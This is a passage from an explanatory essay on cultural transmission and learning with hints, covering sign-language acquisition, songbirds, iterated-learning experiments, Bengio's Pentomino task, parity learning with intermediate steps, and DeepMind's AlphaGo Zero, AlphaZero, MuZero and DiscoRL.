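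The age at which someone starts learning a sign language matters too. *American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills* describes tests of 30 adults who had used American Sign Language every day for at least 30 years. All of them understood basic word order almost perfectly. But those who first encountered the language after age 12 had trouble with the grammatical parts that signers add to a sign, and often left out obligatory ones. Even those who started between ages four and six did worse on these parts than those who had learned from deaf parents since birth.

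Learning a first language late can also affect how well people learn later languages. *The influence of language deprivation in early childhood on L2 processing* compares three groups who learned English as a second language. Deaf people who had learned their first language late did significantly worse than both deaf people who had signed since birth and hearing people who had grown up with another spoken language.

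*First language acquisition differs from second language acquisition in prelingually deaf signers* (Cormier, Schembri and colleagues, 2012) reports that the later deaf people started learning British Sign Language, up to about the age of eight, the less accurately they judged its grammar. Among those who started after that age, accuracy did not fall with starting age, apparently because they already had English as a first language.

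So an individual child seems to need examples of language early in life. The first children in Managua could give younger children only a rudimentary language, but it was enough for the younger ones to learn from and improve.

### Zebra finches without a song to copy

Repeating the Nicaraguan case as an experiment on children would be unethical, but biologists have done something similar with zebra finches, whose young males learn their song by imitating adult males. *De novo establishment of wild-type song culture in the zebra finch* (Fehér, Wang and colleagues, 2009) describes 17 males that grew up without hearing an adult male sing. Their songs had an irregular rhythm, and many syllables were drawn out or stuttered.

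The researchers then housed 13 young males, one at a time, with some of these isolated birds as tutors. The pupils typically imitated all of their tutor's syllables. They copied the length of short syllables closely but corrected the long ones by shortening them. One syllable that lasted 367 milliseconds in the tutor's song lasted 243 in his pupil's. Some pupils then became tutors themselves, and the researchers continued some of these lines for up to five generations.

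The table shows how much of the gap between isolated and normal song the pupils closed, using the averages that Fehér and colleagues report. The last column combines eight birds from the second and later generations.

| Feature of the song | First generation | Later generations |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the sound | 59% | 75% |
| How long a sound stays the same | 57% | 77% |
| Rhythm | 31% | 44% |

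Fehér and colleagues conclude that the songs evolved towards normal in three to four generations. The later pupils no longer differed significantly from normal birds in sound quality, but their rhythm had moved less than halfway to normal. The researchers also started a colony with one isolated male and three females in a converted refrigerator, where rhythm progressed the most.

They explain the trend with a simple model. If *P<sub>n</sub>* measures the song in generation *n*, the next generation's song is

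$$P_{n+1}=G+E+c\,P_n,$$

where *G* stands for the effect of the pupil's genes, *E* for influences other than the tutor, and *c* for how strongly the pupil follows the tutor. If *c* were 1, copying errors would pile up and the song would drift without limit. If *c* is between 0 and 1, the founder's influence shrinks to *c<sup>n</sup>* after *n* generations. The average song then settles near (*G* + *E*)/(1 − *c*), whatever the founder sang. A finch's genes therefore do not have to contain the normal song. They can contain a bias in how the bird copies, which takes several generations to have its full effect.

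Such a bias may lead a species back to its general kind of song, but it can't restore a particular local tradition that no one remembers. *Rescue of the traditional song culture of a critically endangered songbird* describes a zoo population of regent honeyeaters in which only two males, both from the wild, sang the typical song of the Blue Mountains in Australia. Conservationists had to tutor the young birds, and eventually 42% of the males in the zoo sang it.

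### An alien language passed from person to person

*Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory* (Kirby, Cornish and Smith, 2008) tested whether passing a language on could give it structure even if nobody tried to improve it. The researchers asked volunteers to learn an "alien" language with a written word for each of 27 pictures. The pictures showed coloured shapes moving in different ways, and the first words were random.

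Each volunteer studied the words for about half of the pictures and then had to name all 27. The answers became the language that the next volunteer had to learn. There were four chains of ten people. None of the volunteers guessed that they were part of a chain, and they were all trying to reproduce the language correctly.

The languages became much easier to learn, but mainly because they lost words. After ten generations, the four chains had 2, 4, 5 and 4 words left. In one language, *tuge* meant anything moving horizontally, *poi* meant anything moving in a spiral, and three other words distinguished bouncing objects by shape. A learner could work out the whole system from half of the pictures, but could not have used it to ask for the blue square rather than the red one.

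Kirby and colleagues therefore changed one thing in a second experiment. If a word stood for several pictures, they kept only one of those pictures in the next volunteer's lessons. This time, between 12 and 23 words survived. In one chain, the words came to consist of three parts, for colour, shape and movement. The one exception was *renana*, the word for a bouncing red circle.

The language became more regular because the experimenters showed each volunteer only part of it. An arbitrary word for a picture disappears as soon as one learner doesn't see it and has to guess, but a rule survives because learners can work it out from other examples.

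The experimenters still helped by removing ambiguous words, which substituted for the need to be understood. The volunteers were also adults who already spoke a language with reusable parts. The University of Edinburgh's *The “alien language” experiment*, an account for general readers, says that the brain is essential to this process but need not specify every detail of language innately.

Senghas and colleagues attribute more to the learner. They think that children naturally tend to break information into parts and put the parts in sequence, and that this tendency has shaped every language. The Nicaraguan evidence suggests that transmission alone is not enough, because signers who were already adolescents never fully adopted the changes that younger children made. However, neither study shows whether children's advantage comes from innate knowledge of language or a more general ability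 to learn.

### Henrich's case for culture

Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard, thinks accumulated culture explains most of what people can do and other animals cannot. *What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) argues that human brilliance comes from sharing information within communities and across generations rather than from innate brainpower. It argues that even the human brain's enormous growth over the last two million years was mainly an adaptation for learning from others and teaching them.

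Counting is one of their examples. Many societies traditionally counted "one, two, three, many", while others counted on parts of the body up to 10, 12, 17 or 28. Written numerals, zero and algebra took thousands of years to develop. A schoolchild who has learned them can solve problems that would have seemed impossible to the cleverest people in earlier societies, though the child's brain at birth need not differ from theirs.

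Henrich and Muthukrishna also describe an experiment in which people learned to tie climbing knots or use photo-editing software from the previous "generation" of volunteers. Some groups had access to more teachers than others. By the final generation, the worst performer in the groups with more teachers did better than the best performer in the others. The learners with more teachers had more hints, and this mattered more than differences in talent.

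But the experiment compared people with people, so it can't show how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees is due to culture. Chimpanzees can copy too, and Kirby and colleagues mention an experiment in which chimpanzees faithfully passed on a way of opening a puzzle box from one animal to the next. Something other than the ability to copy must explain why no chimpanzee culture has produced algebra, and differences in brains are an obvious candidate.

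Henrich's theory also has to explain how culture started. A large brain uses a lot of energy, and the extra capacity to learn from others is useful only if they know things worth learning. But they are unlikely to know much without large brains. Henrich has speculated that life on the ground helped our ancestors solve this problem, because it freed their hands, brought them into larger groups and made it easier to find tools that others had left behind. After that, knowledge and brains could grow together, much as songs and brains do in Hillis's parable.

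### Does a machine need a culture?

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) uses a similar account of human history to criticise some researchers' prediction of a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in AI capability like the one that separated humans from other animals. Pope argues that the human jump happened because evolution had been extraordinarily wasteful. Nearly everything an animal learns in its life disappears when it dies, and only small changes in genes carry over. Culture let people pass on some of what they learned.

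Pope roughly calculates that if a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person goes through about 1.2 billion updates for every one that evolution makes. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn reaches the next generation, culture would still advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes. He argues that AI developers don't waste learning on this scale, so no similar jump is available to them.

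If Pope is right, Cotra's estimate of the computation needed to rerun evolution seems a weaker guide to how much intelligence requires, because most of what animals learned died with them. A machine that retained what it learned might need far less computation.

But Pope's account may be too simple. Many animals pass on more than their genes, for instance when their young imitate them. Perhaps our ancestors could pass on what they learned long before they had much worth passing on, and the rare event was the start of a culture that could keep growing. The Nicaraguan case fits this possibility, because the children's brains could already learn a language, but none appeared until they had a community in which to develop one.

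The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubts that machines need culture. A few years before Pope's essay, he responded to a blog post that applied Muthukrishna, Henrich and others' mathematical model of cultural evolution to AI. Shah argued that people need to learn from each other because their lives are short and large brains require disproportionately more resources. A machine doesn't have to age or die, and he expected its resource needs to grow only in proportion to its size.

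Suppose that the resources a brain needs grow with the square of its capacity, as in that model. A brain with enough capacity to make a thousand discoveries alone would need a million units of resources. A thousand brains that could each make one discovery, and had two more units of capacity for learning from others, would need nine units each, or 9,000 in total. If the resources needed instead grow in proportion to capacity, the single large brain needs only 1,000 units and the thousand small ones need 3,000, so it would take fewer resources for one machine to make all the discoveries itself.

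Shah's argument works well if culture is only a way of storing and sharing discoveries. But in the alien-language experiment, transmission also improved the language, because every new learner had to rebuild it from partial evidence. A single learner with a perfect memory could have kept all 27 random words forever. A machine might not need a society to get some of the same benefit, since an engineer could regularly train a new network on a sample of the old one's output.

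Shah expected that, in practice, machines would learn from people, because this would let them use the knowledge people have already built up.

### A group that makes its own hints

The Nicaraguan children are good evidence that learners can find an answer nobody already has. Nobody knew Nicaraguan Sign Language before the children created it, so nobody could have taught it to them. *Birth of a Language in the Backlands of Brazil* describes another new sign language, Cena, which arose in a village, so the Nicaraguan case was not a one-off.

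But the individual learners did have hints. A child who joined the school in 1985 saw hundreds of others signing every day and could learn a language from their examples. Home signers, who had no such examples, developed far less language. This fits Yoshua Bengio's theory that signals from other people guide each person's learning. The group produced these hints itself, and each cohort passed on better ones than it had received.

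For an engineer, this means the hints could come from other machines instead of people. A population of programs might develop its own language and knowledge, the possibility Hillis's parable left open. But the children started with brains that evolution had already shaped for learning language, whether through innate knowledge or a more general ability. None of these studies shows that learners without such a starting point could do the same.

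The speed of the Nicaraguan case may also be misleading. Children created the core of a grammar within about twenty years, probably because their way of learning favoured that kind of structure. Other parts of culture developed much more slowly. According to Henrich and Muthukrishna, people seem to have invented the wheel only once. A group of machines might therefore quickly develop whatever its inductive biases favour and still take a very long time to discover the rest of what people know.

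## The Pentomino task: a neural network with and without hints

The Nicaraguan children learned from one another's signs. In *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima* (2012), Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a pioneer of neural networks, proposed an explanation for why a capable brain would need such help. Gülçehre and Bengio (2016) tested part of this explanation in *Knowledge Matters* by giving the same network a puzzle about shapes, with hints and without.

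### Why a lone learner might get stuck

Bengio assumes that a brain learns roughly as a neural network does, by local descent. It makes small changes to the strengths of its connections that, on average, reduce its error. His main reason is that thoughts can change in a fraction of a second, but the connections between neurons change only gradually.

Such a learner can stall at a local minimum, a setting that no small change improves even though a much better setting exists. In practice it is hard to tell whether a network has reached a local minimum, because its error may also stop falling where the slope is nearly flat or where almost every direction leads uphill. Bengio therefore uses the term "effective local minimum" for any point where training stalls. A different training method might escape that point.

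One layer of neurons can detect an edge in a picture, but pictures of a concept such as "human" may have hardly any pixels in common. Bengio thinks a brain needs many layers, each building on the one below, to represent such a concept efficiently. Experiments of the time suggested that deep networks were harder to train. When researchers trained all the layers together from a random start, extra layers could make the results worse. When they first trained the layers one at a time, the network reached better solutions that none of the random starts had found. Bengio concluded that one person is unlikely to discover high-level abstractions by chance.

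This evidence is dated. Gülçehre and Bengio acknowledged that researchers had since trained quite deep networks successfully on large amounts of labelled data, but they said that success depends on the task.

People do learn high-level abstractions, so something must help them. According to the guided learning hypothesis, the help comes from other people, whose signals act as hints. Suppose two people look at the same scene and one names something in it. Bengio assumes that brains try to predict whatever they observe, including what others say. To predict the word, the listener's brain has to develop features that match the speaker's concept. The speaker could not pass on the neural connections behind the concept, because the strength of each one makes sense only alongside the others in the same brain. But a few words about a shared scene may be enough to move the listener's brain to a point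 from which ordinary learning works.

Bengio allows that some abstractions are innate. Newborns can detect simple faces, for example, an ability that evolution had plenty of time to produce. Many of the abstractions people use today are too recent for that, so at least one person must have discovered each of them. Bengio proposes that people recombine ideas they have learned from others and then refine the combinations. This could speed up the search exponentially if people could improve each part separately, but he concedes that ideas usually depend on one another.

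Other learners can also pass on mistakes. Cox and Adams (2020), in *A Minimal Model of the Interaction of Social and Individual learning*, simulated learners, each a single artificial neuron, that tried to pick one hidden signal out of a mixture. The learning rule was slightly imprecise, so some learners settled on a wrong solution. When they learned from one another, both right and wrong solutions spread.

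The guided learning hypothesis is only that guidance makes abstractions much easier to learn. The conclusion that abstractions are out of practical reach without guidance also depends on Bengio's premise that a lone learner is unlikely to find them. The Pentomino experiment tests this premise on a small scale.

### Three shapes in a picture

Each image in Gülçehre and Bengio's task is 64 by 64 pixels, in pure black and white, and contains three pentominoes, simple shapes that resemble Tetris pieces. The task is to decide whether all three are the same kind. There are ten kinds, and each can appear in four orientations and two sizes, so two of the same kind may look different. Each shape is centred in its own block on an eight-by-eight grid.

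The network had two parts. The lower part processed one block at a time, using the same parameters for all 64 blocks, and produced 11 numbers for each. The upper part used all 704 numbers to produce the final answer.

The hint was the kind of shape in each block. With hints, the researchers first trained the lower part of the network to recognise which of the ten kinds, if any, a block contained, and then trained the upper part on the final question. Without hints, they trained both parts together and marked only the final answer.

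The version without hints still had one built into its structure. The network's blocks lined up exactly with the grid, so no shape ever fell across two of them.

The table shows the percentage of wrong answers on new images. Guessing gives about 50%.

| Method | 20,000 training images | 40,000 | 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part network with hints | 30.7 | 3.1 | 0.01 |
| Same network without hints | 48.6 | 36.0 | 12.4 |
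| Larger two-part network without hints | not tested | not tested | 6.7 |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 49.8 | 49.8 | 49.8 |
| Support vector machine, an older standard method | 50.2 | 50.2 | 49.6 |

Most of the other standard methods also stayed near 50% error, though one unusual type of network reached 31.9% with 80,000 images. The built-in structure therefore made a large difference, and so did the hints. With 40,000 images, the network made more than eleven times as many errors without hints as with them.

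Each half of the task was easy by itself. The lower part learned to recognise the shapes in one pass through 40,000 images. When the researchers gave an ordinary network the kinds of shape directly, it soon answered the final question perfectly. The difficulty came from learning both halves at once from a single yes-or-no answer.

The researchers also tried giving the network hints only during its first pass through 40,000 images, after which it still got 39% of new images wrong. They then continued training it with the final answers alone. By the eighteenth pass, it made no errors on either old or new images. This fits Bengio's idea that a hint can move a learner to a point from which it can learn the rest without hints.

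### More images and better settings

Gülçehre and Bengio tested whether more data could replace the hints by training networks on a stream of images that never repeated. After about a million images, a network without hints still got 27.5% wrong. Another, trained without a step called standardization, got 50.1% wrong after 1.58 million.

Standardization rescales each output of the lower part so that, over a batch of images, its average is zero and its standard deviation is one. It adds no information about shapes, but without it the two-part network did no better than chance, even with hints. The hints were therefore not enough by themselves, and the network achieved partial success only when they were combined with this general training technique.

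The hints also contained far more information than the final answers. Specifying which three blocks are occupied and by which shapes takes roughly 23 bits per image, while a yes or no takes one. The hints for 40,000 images therefore came to about 920,000 bits. The network trained on a million images without hints received slightly more than that in final answers, but made almost nine times as many errors. The runs used different settings, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the content of the hints mattered as well as the amount of information.

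The larger network in the table achieved its 6.7% with only 80,000 images, after an extensive search for good settings. Without hints, success depended heavily on the details of the network and its training, so it is risky to conclude from any one failure that the task requires hints.

### Was the network really stuck?

The two-part network without hints made no errors on its training images, even when it got nearly half of the new ones wrong. It had memorised the answers instead of learning the rule. Bengio defines an effective local minimum by the error on new examples, so the term still applies, although training had not stalled in the ordinary sense. Gülçehre and Bengio concluded that the hints made the right solution easier to reach and discouraged memorisation.

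They were also unsure whether local minima were the obstacle, and cited recent research suggesting that true local minima are not generally why neural networks stall. They left open whether a network without hints would eventually solve the task perfectly, given enough time or a different design.

Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, showed that a neural network could learn the task without hints. Their plain network had five small layers, no special lower part, and 98.5% fewer parameters than Gülçehre and Bengio's large one. During training, it received only the final answers. With 80,000 training images it got about 1% of new images wrong, and with 486,000 it got none wrong. Even a reproduction of the original network made progress after more than a thousand passes through the data.

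The improvement came from four general techniques: a better way to choose the starting parameters, a smoother response for each artificial neuron, a method that adapts the size of each update, and batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs much as standardization does. Ramapuram and Webb describe such techniques as knowledge that researchers have turned into reusable parts. People still supplied that knowledge, but it was about how to train networks, so someone who knew nothing about the puzzle could have chosen the same techniques.

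So hints were not necessary for this task, though they still made it easier to learn. With 80,000 images, Ramapuram and Webb's network made about a hundred times as many errors as the older network had made with hints.

They then made the puzzle harder. In one version of their All-Pairs task, an image contains eight symbols of up to four kinds, and the answer is yes if every symbol can pair off with another of its kind. A person made one mistake in a hundred images. None of the conventional networks they tried exceeded 92% accuracy, even after 100 million training images.

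Ramapuram and Webb's own network, TypeNet, got every test image right in all ten runs. It adds up how strongly each part of the image resembles a few learned types, which gives its later layers something like a count of the symbols. They chose this design after finding that an ordinary network could easily solve the puzzle when given the true counts. TypeNet therefore had a structural hint, though one that could be useful for other tasks. With fourteen symbols of up to seven kinds, their best result was 98%.

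Solving a puzzle like this also doesn't guarantee that a network has learned the general idea of sameness. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) recounts a 2022 study by Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers in which networks were good at judging whether things were the same in images like those they had trained on, but did much worse on images that looked substantially different. The 2025 paper found that networks can learn the relation through meta-learning, which uses many related tasks to teach a network how to learn new ones. The choice of training tasks also gives the network some help.

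### Why intermediate targets help

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah disagreed with Gülçehre and Bengio about why training fails in such tasks. In a very similar experiment, they found that the cause was gradients that carry almost no information about the right answer, rather than local minima.

Each image in their experiment showed a line that sloped either up or down. The network received several images at once and had to determine whether the number of downward slopes was odd or even. When the researchers marked only the final answer, the network learned the task for one or two images but failed completely for three, even after 20,000 training steps. When they also marked the slope in each image, it quickly reached a good solution.

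The second half of this task is parity, the problem of the hidden switches. As noted earlier, a learner that has found all but one of the relevant bits does no better than chance, and a small example shows why. Write each bit as +1 or −1, so that the parity of several bits is their product. Suppose the right answer is *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>3</sub>, and a learner has already found two of the three bits and guesses *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>. Its guess is right whenever *x*<sub>3</sub> is +1, which happens half the time. The average agreement between the guess and the answer is

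$$\mathbb{E}[(x_1x_2)(x_1x_2x_3)]=\mathbb{E}[x_3]=0,$$

because each squared bit equals 1.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved a limit on how much the gradient can reveal. Suppose the right answer is equally likely to be any of *N* functions that are uncorrelated with one another, as different parities are. Then the variance of the gradient across these possible answers is at most

$$\frac{G^2}{N},$$

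where *G* limits how sensitively the network's output responds to its parameters. The gradient therefore typically differs from one possible answer to another by no more than *G*/√*N*. Any subset of 30 bits could be the relevant one, which gives 2<sup>30</sup> possible parities and a difference of at most *G*/32,768. In their experiments, learning failed at around 30 bits. For a given *G*, a larger or deeper network doesn't escape the limit.

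Now suppose there are 128 bits, of which 64 matter. A learner that receives only final answers has to find the right subset among about 2.4 × 10<sup>37</sup>, which is too many to search. If a trainer instead marks every result in the tree of pairs described earlier, the learner has 63 results to learn, each of which depends on only two earlier values. Even at the last step, there are fewer than 18,000 possible pairs, so each search is easy.

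In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua proved that such marks make parity learnable. They considered a network that reads the bits and then produces each intermediate result in turn. In training it receives the correct earlier results, but afterwards it uses its own, so its mistakes could pile up. They showed that the final error rate is at most the sum of the error rates at the individual steps. If each of the 63 steps goes wrong once in 10,000 times, for example, the final answer is wrong at most 0.63% of the time. Since each step is simple, the number of updates needed grows only polynomially with the number of bits.

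Their proof concerns an older type of network, so they also trained transformers. On 32 bits, a transformer learned the task easily with intermediate marks, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million steps. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki) later proved that a simplified transformer can learn any such parity in a single update if it receives the correct intermediate results.

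### Slow progress that nobody can see

A network that seems stuck may still be learning. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained many kinds of ordinary networks, without feedback on intermediate steps, on parities in which only two, three or four bits mattered. Typically, a network performed at chance for a long time and then suddenly began answering correctly.

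Barak and colleagues' analysis showed that the gradient was slightly stronger for the relevant bits. This difference built up steadily, but it did not affect the error rate until almost the end. The networks do not seem to have been trying subsets at random, because a random search sometimes succeeds early by luck, and the researchers saw no early success in a million runs.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' limit allows for this. If three bits out of 50 matter, there are only 19,600 possible answers, and the gradient can differ between them by up to *G*/140, a weak signal that a network can still use. The signal fades quickly as more bits matter. Barak and colleagues found that the number of steps grew roughly as a power of the total number of bits, with an exponent proportional to the number that mattered.

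Gülçehre and Bengio had seen something similar in a simplified version of their task, where one network stayed at chance for about 120 training passes before learning to solve it. The Pentomino task therefore seems closer to computing the parity of a few bits than of 64. A hint saves a great deal of time, but longer training and better methods can replace it.

*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the argument about uninformative gradients does not prove that stochastic gradient descent, which updates the network on a few examples at a time, can never learn large parities. The gradients from individual examples contain enough information for the right algorithm to reconstruct the parity. Wies and colleagues note that researchers have made stochastic gradient descent learn parities efficiently by choosing very elaborate starting parameters, although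 people supply part of the solution by choosing them.

### How much help is enough?

Wies and colleagues also proved, more generally, that a neural network can efficiently learn any function computable in polynomial time if the network receives enough intermediate marks. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions cannot be learned efficiently from final answers alone.

This proof doesn't settle the case for hints, because the marks it uses are very detailed. A circuit of simple logic gates can calculate any such function, and the trainer marks the output of every gate. Anyone who could do that would already have a program for the task, and nobody has such a circuit for general intelligence. Wies and colleagues left open whether a few marks could give a similar advantage, and which practical tasks need any.

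Later research has found that a learner may need the intermediate steps only while it learns. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified transformer can learn a hidden parity from written-out steps and then, as the trainer removes them, learn to give the answer directly. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves a similar result for a transformer with several layers. These transformers resemble the Pentomino network that received hints for only one pass.

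The transition doesn't happen automatically. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports that transformers that had learned to write out the steps of a parity calculation were perfect on inputs of 8 to 256 bits. When the researchers erased the written steps, accuracy fell to about 50%. Other models had to answer without writing anything down. Those trained only on final answers reached 66% accuracy on 8 bits and 50% on longer inputs. When training also included intermediate targets, 15 of 18 models learned the task.

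Hints also work better when teachers agree on how to give them. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) describes transformers that learned parities of 100 bits from step-by-step solutions. When every solution took the relevant bits in the same order, the number of examples needed hardly depended on how many bits were relevant. When the order varied between solutions, the number of examples grew roughly in proportion to the number of relevant bits, although learning was still easier than with no steps at all. A group of learners with shared conventions may therefore give better hints than one without.

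A trainer may not need to grade any intermediate steps if enough of the training problems are easy. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified transformer that had to follow a path through a network of linked points. It could not solve the task without writing out intermediate steps, but it was rewarded only for a correct final answer. When enough of the training problems were short, it learned to follow one link at a time and could then follow longer paths than those in its training. Without short problems, learning became infeasible.

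The short problems played much the same role as the rewards for simpler functions in Avida. In this experiment the researchers chose the mixture of problems, but a natural environment can contain easy and hard versions of the same problem without anyone arranging them.

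## AlphaGo Zero: mastering a game without human games

A learner can also meet easy problems before hard ones by playing against itself, because its opponent starts as a beginner and improves at the same rate. Researchers call this self-play. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, used it to build a program that mastered the board game Go without training on any human games.

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A program cannot check every possible sequence of moves, so it has to estimate which moves are worth examining and who is ahead.

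DeepMind's first program, AlphaGo, got much of this judgement from people. According to Google's announcement, *AlphaGo*, DeepMind trained its neural networks on 30 million moves from human experts' games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes two networks. One suggested moves, and it first learned to imitate the experts and then improved by reinforcement learning. The other learned to predict the winner by training on games that the first played against itself. AlphaGo combined the two with a search through possible continuations. It defeated the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

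The successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random parameters and learned only from its own games.

### A network that learns from its own search

AlphaGo Zero has a single network. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and a forecast *v* of the result, where +1 is a win for the player whose turn it is and −1 is a loss. Before training, both outputs are meaningless.

To choose a move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows one line of play a little further than before. At every step it picks the move *a* with the highest value of

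$$Q(a)+c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}.$$

Here *Q*(*a*) is the average forecast from the simulations that have tried move *a*, *P*(*a*) is the network's probability for it, *N*(*a*) is the number of times the search has tried it, *N* is the total number of tries for all moves in that position, and *c* is a constant. The second term favours moves that have a high probability from the network and that the search has rarely tried.

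Suppose that the network gives move A a probability of 50% and move B only 5%, that the simulations of A average a forecast of 0.1, and that *c* is 1. Leaving other moves aside, the search will first try B after 18 visits to A. If B turns out well, its average rises and the search visits it more often. B may end up with 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations despite its low initial probability.

The share of visits is therefore usually a better guide than the network's initial estimate. Near the end of a game, some simulations reach finished positions, which the program scores by the rules. So the search can find some correct answers even when the network is untrained.

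After each game, the program stores every position together with the visit shares π and the eventual winner *z*. Gradient descent then reduces the error

$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a,$$

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The first part improves the forecast of the winner, and the second moves the network's probabilities *p* towards the search's. In the example, training would raise B from 5% towards 75%. The next search starts from this better guess, so it finds still better moves for the network to learn.

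The loop deals with two of the difficulties that hold back learners without hints. First, a beginner who played only Lee Sedol would lose every game and learn nothing from the results, whereas a player who faces himself wins half the time. Second, the result of a long game gives little information about which moves were good, so the search provides a target for every move. These targets serve much the same purpose as the intermediate marks in the parity experiments, except that the program calculates them itself.

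### What the human games were worth

In the first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After 36 hours, it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. At the end of the run, it beat AlphaGo Lee in a match by 100 games to 0.

Some of this improvement came from a better network. Silver and colleagues trained the old and new network designs on the same self-play games and found that the new design alone added roughly 1,200 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The 100–0 result therefore doesn't show that training on human games had limited AlphaGo Lee's strength.

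A fairer comparison used the new design for both players. The researchers trained a second network to predict expert moves, and it matched the expert's move 60.4% of the time. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player defeated it within the first 24 hours of training. Self-play was thus a better way to learn Go than imitating experts, though someone who wanted the best possible player could use both.

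DeepMind had also built AlphaGo Master, which had the same learning method and network design as AlphaGo Zero but started its training from human games and used features of the position that people had selected. After a second training run of 40 days and 29 million games with a larger network, AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11. The table gives the ratings from a separate tournament.

| Program | Human games in training | Elo rating |
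|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | No | 5,185 |
| The same network without search | No | 3,055 |

The match with Master is good evidence that human games were unnecessary, but weaker evidence that they did harm, because Master also differed from AlphaGo Zero in other ways. It used hand-picked features, and it played some simulated games quickly to the end to evaluate positions.

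AlphaGo Zero rediscovered a lot of human Go knowledge during training. After three hours, it played like a beginner who focuses on capturing stones. After 19 hours, its play showed the basics of influence and territory. It found standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later dropped some of them for variations nobody had known. However, it did not learn everything in the order people do. People learn about "ladders", chains of forced captures that can run across the whole board, in their first lessons, but AlphaGo Zero learned to use them only late in training.

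### What the designers still supplied

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that AlphaGo Zero used. Anyone adapting the program to another game would have to replace that knowledge.

AlphaGo Zero's designers gave it the complete rules of Go, so it could determine the legal moves, the position that would follow from each, and when a game was over. They also gave it an exact scoring method, because the rules people normally use do not give a clear result if a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries. The network's input was a 19 by 19 grid, like the board. The designers also used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position makes no difference, which turns each position into eight training examples, and the fact that swapping the colours makes almost no difference.

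This short list covers only knowledge of Go, and nothing on it concerns strategy. The designers also chose the search method, the learning rule and a type of network that had worked well for recognising images. They tuned the search settings automatically, using a network from a preliminary run.

### Removing more

Over the next eight years, DeepMind removed more of the human input that AlphaGo Zero had received. David Silver, who has since founded his own AI company, co-authored the papers on all four systems in the table.

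| System | What the designers removed | What they still supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Human games and hand-picked features | Rules, scoring, board grid, symmetries, search method, learning rule |
| AlphaZero | Symmetries and most tuning for individual games | Rules, scoring, board grid, search method, learning rule |
| MuZero | Use of the rules inside the search | A working copy of the game, legal moves in the current position, search method, learning rule |
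| DiscoRL | The learning rule | Environments with rewards, and a method for improving learning rules |

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied almost the same method, now called AlphaZero, to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero used the same settings for all three games, except for the amount of randomness that made it try unusual moves, which they scaled to the typical number of legal moves. They also had to specify how to represent each game's pieces and moves, and when to call an overlong game of chess or shogi a draw.

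In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero beat the leading chess program, Stockfish, with 28 wins and 72 draws. It beat the shogi champion, Elmo, with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses, and the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 to 40. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, calls AlphaZero the first demonstration that a game program can be both general and strong, and notes that it slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero without exploiting Go's symmetries. But AlphaZero played 21 million games of Go, more than four times as many as the three-day AlphaGo Zero, so the extra experience may have made up for the missing hint about symmetry.

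Only the method was general. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the one that played chess could not play Go.

MuZero also had to learn how its moves would change the game. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced the rules in the search with another network. This network turns the current position into a list of numbers and predicts how a move would change that list. Training only requires the numbers to be useful for predicting good moves, rewards and the final result, so they do not have to describe the board.

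MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. During training, a program with the rules built in still determined the legal moves and the winner. The researchers' knowledge of the rules also affected the design. In chess, they gave MuZero the last 100 positions, instead of the eight AlphaZero received, so that it could predict draws correctly.

The same method worked on 57 Atari video games, with the picture on the screen as input. MuZero outscored the best previous system on 42 of them. It trained on 20 billion frames per game, which is more than ten years of continuous play, but a version that used only about 39 days' worth also did well.

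DiscoRL removed the learning rule that people had written in all the earlier systems, the formula that determines how experience changes the network. Oh et al. (2025) replaced this formula with a second network, which started out random. Hundreds of agents learned with the rule it produced, each in its own environment. The researchers measured how well the agents did, calculated which changes to the second network would have made them do better, made those changes, and repeated the process. The agents also made predictions whose meaning nobody had specified, and the rule came to use them to anticipate events such as large rewards.

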